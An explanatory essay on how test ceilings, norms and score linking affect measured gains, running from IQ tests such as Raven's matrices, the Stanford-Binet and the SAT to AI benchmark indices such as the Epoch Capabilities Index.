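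The percentages above 24 offer a rough check, because a man with 25 right and a man with 40 right both count as above 24. If scores follow a bell curve, 24 was 0.49 standard deviations above the average when 31.2 per cent of men beat it, and 0.92 below the average when 82.2 per cent did. The average therefore rose by 1.41 standard deviations, or about 21 IQ points, in roughly thirty years. Flynn's 18 points cover a slightly shorter period, and both results come to around 0.7 points a year.

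Flynn's correction recovers the gain of the median test-taker. It can't show whether the ablest people gained as much, and researchers who overlooked this sometimes concluded that they hadn't. In *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2000), John Raven, the son of the test's inventor, admits to one such mistake. In 1979 he tested a national sample of British children on the standard 60-question version and compared them with children tested in 1938. He suggested at the time that scores had risen mainly among the less able. But a fifteen-year-old at the 95th percentile in 1979 already answered 57 of the 60 questions correctly, so the best adolescents could hardly have shown a large gain.

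### Harder questions

The obvious remedy is to add harder questions, and John Raven's father had already written some for the Advanced Progressive Matrices, which he designed to distinguish among the top 20 per cent of the population. When John Raven tested 645 adults in the Scottish town of Dumfries in 1992, the researcher first gave each person a short set of advanced questions and marked it on the spot. The result determined whether the person then took the standard test or the main advanced one. Able people therefore got questions that were hard enough for them, and nobody else had to take a test far beyond their ability.

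Raven compared the 1992 results on the advanced test with British norms from 1962. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 36 at age 20.

| Percentile | 1962 | 1992 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 9 | 22 | 13 |
| 75th | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| 90th | 21 | 31 | 10 |
| 95th | 24 | 33 | 9 |

The most able people had clearly improved too. The 1962 norms were estimates from an earlier study. The people in Dumfries did the main test at home in their own time, although Raven found that this made little difference. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain a rise from 24 to 33.

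The smaller rises in the bottom two rows of the table may reflect the advanced test's approaching ceiling rather than smaller gains among the ablest people, since someone with 33 right out of 36 can gain only three more points. By 1992 its scores formed an almost perfect bell curve across the whole adult population, so it had become a good general test but was no longer a specialist one. The standard test also needed replacing for able people, and a later version, Standard Progressive Matrices Plus, has harder questions within the same total of 60. Changing the questions interrupts the record of raw scores that had made the Dutch gains easy to see.

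Very hard questions also take up time in every session, and the examiner learns something from them about only a few people. *Don't Throw Away the Old Binet*, by Silverman and Kearney, quotes an interview with Elizabeth Hagen, who helped develop the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet. Hagen had been working with some non-verbal questions that only children in classes for the gifted could solve, and considered them unsuitable because "they aren't functional for a wide enough group". A publisher has to sell a test that schools can give to everyone in a reasonable time, and most schools care more about diagnosing learning difficulties than about ranking exceptional children.

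### Extended norms

Sometimes the norms stop separating high scorers before the test runs out of questions. On the WISC-V, each subtest has an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the ordinary norms stop at 19. A child who has just turned six reaches 19 on the vocabulary subtest with a raw score of 31, and every higher raw score, up to the maximum of 54, also earns 19. Researchers found the same fault at the bottom of the scale.

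Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, extended the table to 28 for subtests and 210 for overall scores. They tried it on 108 highly gifted children, whose average IQ rose only from 134.9 to 136.3. About 43 per cent got a higher IQ than before, and the group's highest IQ rose from 156 to 162. The effect was larger on verbal comprehension, where the top score rose from 155 to 180.

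This takes almost no work when the raw scores are already on file, but it helps young children far more than older ones. At eleven and a half, a child needs a raw score of 46 on vocabulary to reach 19, and a perfect raw score of 54 earns only 23. The matrix subtest norms at the same age become very coarse near the top. A child with 28 correct answers scores 18, and the next four correct answers raise the score to 20, 22, 24 and 27. Each of those answers adds at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a child could get one by a lucky guess because the test is multiple choice.

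Extended norms also arrive late. The WISC-V came out in 2014, but Raiford and colleagues could not check the extension until psychologists had used the test long enough to find a reasonable number of children who exceeded the ordinary norms. A child may also have no higher raw score to convert. In an online discussion that bronxmom (2009) began by asking about similar norms for the previous edition, another parent says the examiner stopped asking questions once the child scored 19, seeing no point in going on.

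### How many people stand behind a very high IQ?

A norms table is most trustworthy where many people in the reference sample had similar scores. The WISC-V sample had 2,200 children, which is large for an individually administered test, but scores follow a bell curve, so very few of those children were at the top.

| IQ above | Expected share of people | Expected number in a sample of 2,200 | Sample needed to expect 30 such people |
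|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 3 | 22,000 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 | 950,000 |
| 180 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 | 600 million |

Even the three children above 145 would be spread over ages six to sixteen, with about 200 children in each year of age, so most year groups would have nobody above 145 to compare a very able child with. The previous edition's actual sample, also of 2,200 children, included none with an overall IQ of 150 or more, according to an extract from the publisher's report in the same online discussion.

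Norms are unstable when only a few people in the sample score at a given level. Raven points out that in a group of 50 people, the 95th percentile depends on the second- and third-highest scores. If one of those two people had slept badly, the norms for everyone at that level would shift.

Test publishers deal with this by assuming that ability follows a bell curve and extending the curve beyond the people they have tested. The estimate that one child in 20 million has an IQ of 180 therefore comes from the curve rather than from a count. Recruiting extra gifted children, as Raiford and colleagues did, helps to show whether the questions still distinguish among them, but it can't show how rare they are because they were chosen for being gifted. The assumption of a bell curve is also open to doubt. Raven found that children's matrices scores within one age group often had two peaks, and some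 specialists in giftedness believe that exceptional children are more common than the curve predicts.

The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, published in 2003, has an experimental "extended IQ" that goes up to 225. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the test's publisher, warns examiners not to expect many scores above 160 and estimates that about 933 people in the United States would score that high. The bell curve gives about 9,000 for a population of 290 million. Any sample would include so few of these people that test results would not have revealed even a tenfold error in the estimate.

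### The fight over the old Stanford-Binet

Many psychologists who worked with gifted children preferred to keep using Form L-M, the 1960 edition of the Stanford-Binet, which was last normed in 1972. Its questions ran from age two through four adult levels, so an examiner could give a bright seven-year-old questions meant for adults. Schools began to throw away the old kits when the fourth edition replaced Form L-M in 1986.

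Silverman and Kearney argued in 1992 that the L-M was the only test that could identify extraordinarily gifted children. They conceded that it was sexist, heavily verbal and dated, with questions in which men earned 20 dollars a week. But they had worked with more than 200 children who scored above 160 on it, and newer tests gave such children scores that were much lower and closer together. Seven children in Maine, for example, scored between 139 and 155 on newer tests and between 169 and 194 on the L-M. Silverman and Kearney wanted examiners to give a modern test first, and to use the L-M only for children who scored near the ceiling on at least three subtests.

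Form L-M of the Stanford-Binet had a high ceiling but old norms, so some of the extra points children scored on it were inflation. Gilman and Revel, in *Current Use of the Stanford Binet, Form L-M*, estimated this inflation at eight or nine points, which is 25 years of the Flynn effect at a third of a point a year. A child might score 145 on a Wechsler test and 195 on the L-M, and they attributed the remaining 40 or so points of the gap to the L-M's higher ceiling. They also doubted whether the Flynn effect applied to the gifted at all, and quoted a 1997 letter from John Wasserman, an official at the test's publisher, who thought that scores at the extremes had probably changed very little.

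Raven's results on the advanced matrices make that doubt hard to sustain, at least for the top 5 per cent. Scores may even have been more inflated for gifted children than for others. Silverman and Kearney themselves reported that highly gifted children lost 10 to 14 points when the 1972 norms replaced those of 1960. Holroyd and Bickley had found an average loss that large only among the youngest children.

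Gilman and Revel's subtraction also doesn't account for how the L-M calculated IQ. The test slightly adjusted the old ratio of mental age to actual age, so a six-year-old who performed like an average eleven-year-old would get an IQ of about 183. This calculation doesn't ensure that only one child in several million gets such a score. Ruf attributes the L-M's very high IQs to the scoring method rather than the age of the norms, and reproduces the publisher's estimates of equivalent scores on the two tests.

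| IQ on Form L-M | Expected IQ on the fifth edition |
|---|---|
| 70 | 75–82 |
| 100 | 96–100 |
| 130 | 114–121 |
| 145 | 122–133 |

The gap almost disappears at 100 and reverses at 70, as if the L-M's scale were stretched at both ends. Old norms alone would make the L-M's scores too high by a similar amount throughout the table, so they can't explain most of the gap at 145. Some of the pattern may be chance, because people with an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to the average on another.

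A stretched scale could still be useful if it ranked children correctly. Ruf lists 19 gifted children and young adults who had taken both tests, and their IQs averaged 154 on the L-M and 128 on the fifth edition. Five of them scored between 176 and 181 on the L-M but between 123 and 142 on the newer test. Two of these five were boys who took the L-M at about six and whose mothers doubted the results. Both later did much less well on school achievement tests than an IQ of 180 would suggest, and they scored 131 and 126 on the newer test. Nineteen hand-picked cases in a bulletin from the company selling the newer test are weak evidence, but they give some reason to think that the L-M's extra points were partly error.

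The L-M had a ceiling too. Silverman and Kearney mention a nine-year-old who got only two questions wrong on the entire test and received an IQ of "229+". Ruf writes that very few examiners found the test practical for bright children over ten.

A publisher could have kept the L-M's hard questions and tested a new sample to correct for the Flynn effect. But an ordinary sample would still have contained almost no children at the level that interested Silverman and Kearney. Their most defensible claim was that the L-M could show that two children with the same Wechsler score differed in what they could do. This requires the L-M to rank children correctly, even if its IQs are wrong.

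### Giving twelve-year-olds a test for school leavers

In the 1970s the psychologist Julian Stanley raised the ceiling without writing a new test. His Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave twelve-year-olds the SAT, which Americans take at about seventeen when applying to university. Children qualify for such "talent searches" with a score around the top 3 to 5 per cent on a test for their own age. Two of these children may have identical marks on that test, but Gilman and Revel report that SAT scores in the group range from the minimum of 200 to the level of students entering the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

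Giving twelve-year-olds the SAT requires no new questions, and many older students have already tried the existing ones. But the SAT's own norms compare these children with people who have had five more years of school, so researchers need separate figures for young test-takers. The children in talent searches are also not a random sample of their age group. The same score may reflect different abilities, since a twelve-year-old may have to reason out a method that a seventeen-year-old has learned in class. The approach works only for children, because there is no test for an older group to give an adult who gets everything right on the hardest adult test.

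Stanley's researchers followed the children into adulthood, so they could compare the scores with later achievements rather than only with other tests. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) traced 320 people in *Top 1 in 10,000* who had scored at least 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT or 630 on the verbal part before the age of 13. Ten years later, they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the ordinary rate, and several had produced notable scientific, technical or literary work.

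That comparison is with the general population, so it would look impressive even if SAT scores did not measure any real differences within the top 1 per cent. *The talented 1 in 10,000*, a blog post by the physicist Hsu (2013), gives a more useful comparison from a later paper on people at the same level when they were 38. About 2 per cent of Americans earn a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. The figure was 22 per cent for people who had scored in the top 1 per cent as children, and 44 per cent for those in the top 0.01 per cent. A test for their own age would have given many of these children much the same score. If the differences between their SAT scores had been mostly luck, the figures of 22 and 44 per cent should have been close.

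The doubling is good evidence that out-of-level scores distinguished groups of very able children, but the scores predicted individual children's outcomes much less well. More than half of the top group did not earn a doctorate, while more than a fifth of the top 1 per cent did. Events after the test may also explain part of the difference. A child with an exceptional SAT score could use it to enter special courses or start university early, and parents who enter a twelve-year-old for a university entrance exam may encourage academic ambition in other ways.

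## How can scores on old and new tests be put on one scale?

When testers replace easy questions with harder ones, the same raw score no longer means the same thing. Someone who gets 57 out of 60 on the standard matrices might get only 24 out of 36 on the advanced version without becoming less able. To follow a trend across the change, testers have to work out which scores on the two tests correspond. Psychologists call this linking, and it requires some of the same people to take both tests or some of the same questions to appear on both.

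### Shared people or shared questions

In the first design, the same people take both tests. Flynn used this method, but he needed only the difference between the two average scores. A full link matches each score on one test to a score on the other. If 84 per cent of the group score below 30 on the old test and 84 per cent score below 24 on the new one, then 24 on the new test corresponds to 30 on the old. The design assumes that nobody's ability changes between the two sittings, that practice gains cancel out, and that both tests measure the same ability.

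The second design works when different people take the tests in different years. The testers keep some questions, called anchor items, unchanged and use them to measure how much the two groups differ in ability. Suppose both groups answer the same 20 anchor items, on which the standard deviation is 4. The earlier group averages 12 right and the later group 14, so the later group is half a standard deviation ahead. Each group also takes its own 40-question test, and both average 25, so the later test must be harder. If the standard deviation on the earlier test is 5, the later group would have averaged about 27.5 on it, so a score of 25 on the later test corresponds to about 27.5 on the earlier one.

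This works only if the anchor items stay equally hard for people of the same ability. They can become easier if schools start teaching the material or the answers leak. This change, known as item drift, makes the later group look more able than it is. The anchor items also have to resemble the rest of the test. Twenty vocabulary questions would be a poor measure of how much two groups differ in reasoning.

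To compare scores from tests several decades apart, testers need a chain of links, and the errors build up. If each link has a random error of about 1 point, a chain of nine has an error of about 3 points, because random errors partly cancel. But if every link is biased by 1 point in the same direction, the total error is 9 points.

### The SAT's new scale

The SAT used anchor items to keep one scale for about fifty years. The College Board, which owns the test, set the scale in the early 1940s so that the average score of about 10,000 test-takers was 500. It then linked each new version to earlier ones through shared questions instead of resetting the average. A score of 500 was therefore meant to represent the same ability in 1990 as in 1941. By 1990, university applicants had become a much larger and more varied group, and their averages were about 425 on the verbal part and 475 on the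 mathematical part.

Publishers of intelligence tests kept resetting the average to 100, which hid a rise in scores. The College Board left its scale alone, so the fall in its scores was visible, but the scale became hard to interpret. A student who scored 450 on both parts might think they were equally good at both, when they were above average in verbal skills and below average in mathematics.

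In April 1995 the College Board "recentered" the SAT scale, so that the average for students finishing school in 1990 became 500 on each part. It also published tables for converting every old score into a new one.

| Old score | New verbal score | New mathematical score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 580 | 520 |
| 600 | 670 | 600 |
| 700 | 760 | 690 |
| 800 | 800 | 800 |

With these tables, researchers could still use the old records. For example, the twelve-year-olds in the *Top 1 in 10,000* study had qualified with a verbal score of at least 630 on the old scale, which is about 690 on the new one. A researcher who used 630 as the cutoff for children tested after 1995 would have held them to a much lower standard.

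The conversion links old and new scores for most students, but it loses information at the top of the verbal scale, where the reset lowered the ceiling and every old score from 730 to 800 became 800. A university could convert an old 730 into a new 800, but it couldn't tell from a new 800 whether the student would once have scored 730 or 790.

### When the content changes

Both versions of the SAT scale applied to much the same kind of test. Intelligence test publishers often change the content and the norms together, which makes the link between old and new scores harder to interpret. Flynn and Weiss (2007), in *American IQ Gains From 1932 to 2002*, examined the third and fourth editions of Wechsler's scale for children, the WISC-III and WISC-IV. Each edition bases the full score on ten subtests, but they share only five: similarities, vocabulary, comprehension, block design and coding.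 The publisher removed subtests such as arithmetic and general knowledge from the full score and added others such as matrix reasoning and digit span.

For the five shared subtests, the difference between a child's old and new scores shows how far the norms have aged. Researchers can make the same comparison for arithmetic and general knowledge, which the WISC-IV kept as supplementary subtests with new norms. The full scores are harder to compare because half of each comes from subtests that don't count towards the other.

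Flynn's method can use an unrepresentative group, but the group's strengths cancel out only if both tests have the same content. Suppose the children in a comparison study score 4 points higher on the five subtests dropped from the full score than on the five that replaced them. These subtests make up half the full score, so the children would score about 2 points higher on the old test even if the population hadn't improved. That difference is as large as the gap between the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5.

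The safest comparison uses only the five subtests that the old and new tests share, which act as a kind of anchor. But it shows a trend only for those five. Scores on arithmetic and general knowledge had risen much more slowly than scores on most subtests, so dropping those two also changes what a gain in "IQ" refers to.

### How much a question reveals about ability

Linking also depends on how much each shared question reveals. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that a simple average treats all questions as interchangeable, although they nearly always differ in difficulty. Item response theory is a family of models that takes these differences into account. A common version gives the chance P of a correct answer as

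P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. The model is called "two-parameter" because each question has two properties, a and b.

Once testers know a and b for a set of questions, they can estimate someone's ability from any selection of them. Two people can answer entirely different questions and still get comparable results, provided that the model is right. The precision of the estimate depends on a quantity called information, which for one question is

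information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question provides the most information when P, the chance of a correct answer, is one-half. If a is 1, that maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units. A question that someone has a 98 per cent chance of answering correctly provides 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 units, about one-thirteenth as much.

| Chance of a correct answer | Information (a = 1) | Questions needed to match 100 evenly balanced ones |
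|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 1,276 |

You learn little from a correct answer if you were almost certain the test-taker would get it right. Someone who gets 98 out of 100 easy questions right would get about 99 right with one more unit of ability. If they had a 50 per cent chance on each question, the same improvement would raise their expected score from 50 to 73. The standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.2 units for 100 questions with a 50 per cent chance of success and 0.7 units for 100 questions with a 98 per cent chance.

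A saturated test provides a weak link between old and new scores. Suppose a new benchmark shares two models with an old one. The stronger model scores 98 per cent on the old benchmark and 50 on the new, while the weaker one scores 50 on the old and 2 on the new. Each benchmark measures one model's ability well and the other's badly, so the scores do little to establish the distance between the two models. A good link needs models that score in the middle range on both benchmarks, which means introducing the new benchmark before the old one is saturated.

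### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI has applied this approach to AI benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which Epoch AI now uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its researchers are co-authors. The formula is nearly the same as the one above:

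expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question and use the percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. They did this because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions were the same.

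Shared test-takers link the tests. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. It can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect their benchmarks.

The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of commonsense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. The published index, the ECI, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These numbers are conventions, like the average IQ of 100. But the ECI isn't reset to an average of 100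 every year, so progress remains visible, as changes did on the old SAT scale.

The benchmarks' slopes matter a good deal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI, which uses abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
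| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 13 points on the common scale to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner.

Epoch AI also tries to limit the effect of saturated benchmarks by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent after corrections. One correction sets the score expected from random guessing to zero, and another allows for faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43 per cent in the main tiers and 40 per cent in the hardest one.

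Small mistakes in the second correction matter most near the ceiling. If 1 per cent of a benchmark's questions are impossible to answer correctly, a model that scores 98 per cent has solved 99 per cent of the valid ones. With a slope of 1, correcting for this raises the model's estimated capability by 0.7 units, but it raises the estimate for a model that scores 50 per cent by only 0.02 units.

### What the index found about the pace of progress

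Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. On the published index, this is roughly 13 points a year, or two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual tests.

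They also looked for a change of pace. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. That is an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, and they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

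Later analyses support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Its data go back to December 2021 but are very uncertain before 2023. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI found 14 points a year for the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for the best models of the older kind. The rates of 6 and 8 are compatible because the second comparison groups models by type rather than by date.

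Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent interval for each model, and the intervals show where the links are weak.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT-13B (March 2023) | 82.3 | 68.2–91.0 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

GPT-5.1's interval is narrow partly because the model is close to GPT-5, whose score is fixed at 150 and therefore has no uncertainty. Old, weak models score near zero on most of the benchmarks, and the strongest models score near the maximum on many. Uncertainty about the strongest models matters most for decisions about danger.

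A single overall score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Anyone worried about cyberattacks would want to know about this reversal, which the overall scores don't show.

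### Choosing questions to suit the model

Questions are most informative when a test-taker has an even chance of answering them correctly, so giving every model the same set is wasteful. John Raven's earlier two-stage testing in Dumfries used the same idea. Computerized adaptive tests go further and choose a new question after every answer.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted this method to language models. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six benchmarks. To test a new model, the program repeatedly estimates the model's ability from its answers so far and picks the remaining question that would be most informative at that level. Weak models get easier questions than strong ones, but their results are on the same scale.

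The experiments used six models whose developers had saved copies at many stages of training. Models normally improve during training, so scores on a good test should rise fairly steadily from one copy to the next. With 10 questions per benchmark, the correlation between the order of the copies and their measured ability was 0.76 for Fluid Benchmarking and 0.48 for an earlier method of picking 10 questions. The adaptive scores also fluctuated less between copies and better predicted how models would rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Fluid Benchmarking outperformed random selection with one-fiftieth as many questions.

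This keeps a benchmark useful for longer by focusing on the hard questions that still separate strong models, but it can't raise the ceiling above the hardest question available. By current standards, the models in the experiments were also small and far from the top of their benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about a model that gets nearly everything right.

Hofmann and colleagues tried putting all six benchmarks on a single scale, but a separate scale for each worked better. This minor finding raises a doubt about the ECI's single scale, although the paper aimed to measure particular skills precisely, whereas the ECI is meant to summarize many skills over several years. The finding still suggests that a dangerous-capability test would do better with its own scale, for example one for biology alone, if enough models had taken related biology tests.

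### Replacing tests and re-testing old models

Many published indices combine scores on several benchmarks and replace those that become saturated. Suppose a model scores 95, 90, 60 and 55 per cent on four tests, an average of 75. The compilers replace the first two with harder tests, on which the model scores 40 and 35. Its average drops to 47.5 even though the model hasn't changed. Readers can therefore compare scores only within the same version of the index.

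Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) shows how quickly the tests used to compare AI models change. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and discusses results on a hard subset of the second version of CritPt, a physics benchmark, and on version 1.1 of a test of factual knowledge. A 5-point gain is easy to interpret if both models took the same tests. To compare either model with one from two years earlier, someone has to run the older model on the current tests or estimate how scores on the old and new tests correspond.

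AI testers can often run an older model on a new test, an advantage that intelligence testers never had. A child who was ten in 1932 would, if still alive, be about a hundred in 2026 and would no longer have the abilities they had at ten. A language model's abilities are stored in a file of numbers, so a copy of that file can take a new test years later in exactly the same state. Saved models made the Fluid Benchmarking experiments possible by letting the researchers test each model at dozens of stages of its training.

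A preserved model can also take two tests without learning from the first, provided it starts each one with no memory of the other, so testers don't need to counterbalance the order. If a preserved model's score on supposedly the same test changes by more than the usual random variation, the testers know that they have changed the test, the scoring or the way they ran it.

The advantage is greatest for models that anyone can download. Outsiders can test other models only while the developer keeps them available. Very old models are also less useful for linking tests, because by the same information formula, a test reveals little about models that score near zero. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and so would its weaker predecessor. A developer would learn more by preserving a series of models and running each new test on the two or three most recent generations.

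Testers also need to preserve the conditions of the test. A model's score can depend heavily on the instructions, the software tools and the amount of computing time it gets. If testers run an old model with its original set-up and a new model with a better one, some of the difference in scores will come from the set-up. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across several settings, which makes sense for finding out what a model can do but means the conditions can vary. Testers need at least one set-up that stays the same to link old and new scores, and they also need the best set-up they can find when they are judging how dangerous a model is.

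### Do the units mean anything?

An index can put models in the right order without showing how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the distances between models on the ECI come from the assumptions built into it. If one pupil gets six mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50 per cent better.

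The ECI's distances depend on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent and a rise from 73 to 88 per cent each count as one unit. Another reasonable choice is a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, which would make the second rise count for only about two-thirds as much as the first. Ho and colleagues fitted both and found that they matched the benchmark data about equally well, with the curve explaining 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8 per cent.

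Federiakin takes the more favourable view that item response theory produces a scale with equal units, though only under several assumptions. The case is strongest when every question has the same discrimination, because one more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every question. When discrimination differs, as it does between WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a 10-point gain on the ECI has a different effect on the odds for each benchmark. Lewis argues that even with equal discrimination, the units would describe success on benchmark questions, which may not increase in proportion to the ability people care about.

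Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad trend. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks for the models of the day. From 2024 onwards, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models had improved most. The meaning of "general capability" may therefore have shifted towards those skills as the models did, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration. Lewis supports this explanation by calculating that benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, but calls it far from conclusive.

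WeirdML is a partial check because it is a single benchmark whose content doesn't shift in this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, and WeirdML was the exception. That fits Lewis's explanation, but there are others. Epoch AI points out that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and that there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

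People who test schoolchildren have faced the same difficulty when linking tests for successive years of school. Depending on the method, the same children can seem to learn faster or more slowly as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which is right. But these testers had thousands of children answering hundreds of questions, while the ECI has only a few hundred models and several dozen benchmarks, with many scores missing.

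The best reply is that a scale can be useful even if its units mean nothing by themselves, because its points can take their meaning from the results they predict. Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts most of the premise. It describes absolute ECI values as meaningless on their own, and claims only that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the index can be used to predict benchmark scores. A rise from 140 to 150, for example, should take a model from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, and anyone can check whether it does. Ho and colleagues also used their scale to predict how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time people need. The scale closely tracked the logarithm of task length (R² = 0.85) and did better than most individual benchmarks.

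This reply works well for ordering models, filling in missing scores and noticing that a new model is unusually strong. It gives much weaker support to the claim that progress has nearly doubled in speed, because that claim compares distances on different parts of the scale, and a different curve or set of benchmarks could change the ratio. The finding would be more convincing if it also appeared in a measure with natural units, such as the cost or time of completing a fixed piece of work.

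A danger threshold requires predictions about the harmful task itself, and success on benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance on that task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

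## Were the gains in intelligence scores real?

After Flynn's survey of 14 nations, few psychologists doubted that people were getting more test questions right than their parents had, but they disagreed about what the gains meant. Flynn, who had subtitled the survey *What IQ Tests Really Measure*, did not think the tests measured intelligence.

### Flynn's argument in 1987

The argument started from the size of the gains, which was about 20 points in a generation among Dutch conscripts. When the average is 100, about 2 per cent of people have an IQ above 130 and 1 in 2,300 has an IQ above 150. If the average rises by 20 points and the norms stay the same, 25 per cent score above 130 and 1 in 44 above 150. If the scores reflected real intelligence, the Netherlands had about fifty times as many exceptionally intelligent young men as a generation earlier.

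Teaching also seemed least able to explain the largest gains, which were on Raven's matrices. Better schooling could account for higher scores in vocabulary and arithmetic, but hardly anyone teaches children to complete abstract patterns, as Raven's matrices require. Flynn calculated that the causes he could identify explained only 5 of the 20 points the Dutch had gained.

Flynn then looked for the achievements such a generation should have produced. He found no burst of discovery or invention in the Netherlands, and SAT scores in the United States had fallen while IQs rose. He concluded that IQ tests measure a skill with only a weak causal link to intelligence, so the skill can improve greatly while intelligence hardly changes.

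The claim about achievement is the weakest part of the argument. There is no agreed way to count a country's intellectual achievements, and the number of patents or discoveries depends on money, laws and institutions as well as talent. SAT scores are also poor evidence, because the group of students taking the test had become larger and more varied.

The argument also works backwards in time, without counting inventions. If scores rose by 29 points between 1909 and 2013, as Pietschnig and Voracek estimated, the average person of 1909 would have an IQ of 71 on the norms of 2013, and almost half the population would score below 70, which is roughly psychologists' cutoff for intellectual disability. But the people of 1909 ran railways, farms and parliaments. A difference of 29 points between two generations therefore can't mean the same thing as a difference of 29 points between two people of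 the same generation.

Flynn's argument counts against using intelligence tests to compare generations, but it doesn't show that the tests fail within a generation. If every runner in a race gets faster shoes, this year's times will be better than last year's although nobody is fitter, and the fittest runner will still tend to win.

### Habits of abstract thinking

By 2007 Flynn had come to believe that the gains reflected a real change in how people think. Fox and Mitchum (2013) summarize this view in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*. A century ago most people worked in farming or industry, and the only symbols they dealt with were familiar letters and numbers. Modern life demands much more abstraction, and people who grow up with it bring the habit of abstract thinking to the test.

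In the similarities subtest, the examiner asks what two things have in common. Flynn and Weiss imagined a child comparing dusk and dawn. The child thinks first of getting up and going to bed, then of the half-lit sky, but rejects both ideas and answers that dusk and dawn separate day and night. A child of an earlier generation might have stopped at the first idea because they had less practice at this kind of classification, rather than because they were less intelligent.

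The later view explains much of the 1987 puzzle. Matrix problems require no taught facts, but people do better on them if they keep looking for a rule they can't immediately see. This habit could raise IQ scores by many points without producing more great scientists, and people in 1909 could have run a railway without it.

However, an explanation this flexible could fit almost any pattern of gains after the fact. Biological explanations make firmer predictions, but the main ones fit the evidence poorly. Fox and Mitchum note that food supplements raise scores only slightly, and that improvements in nutrition don't match the timing or location of the gains. They also cite a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers that found the rise within families, which genetic change in the population can't explain.

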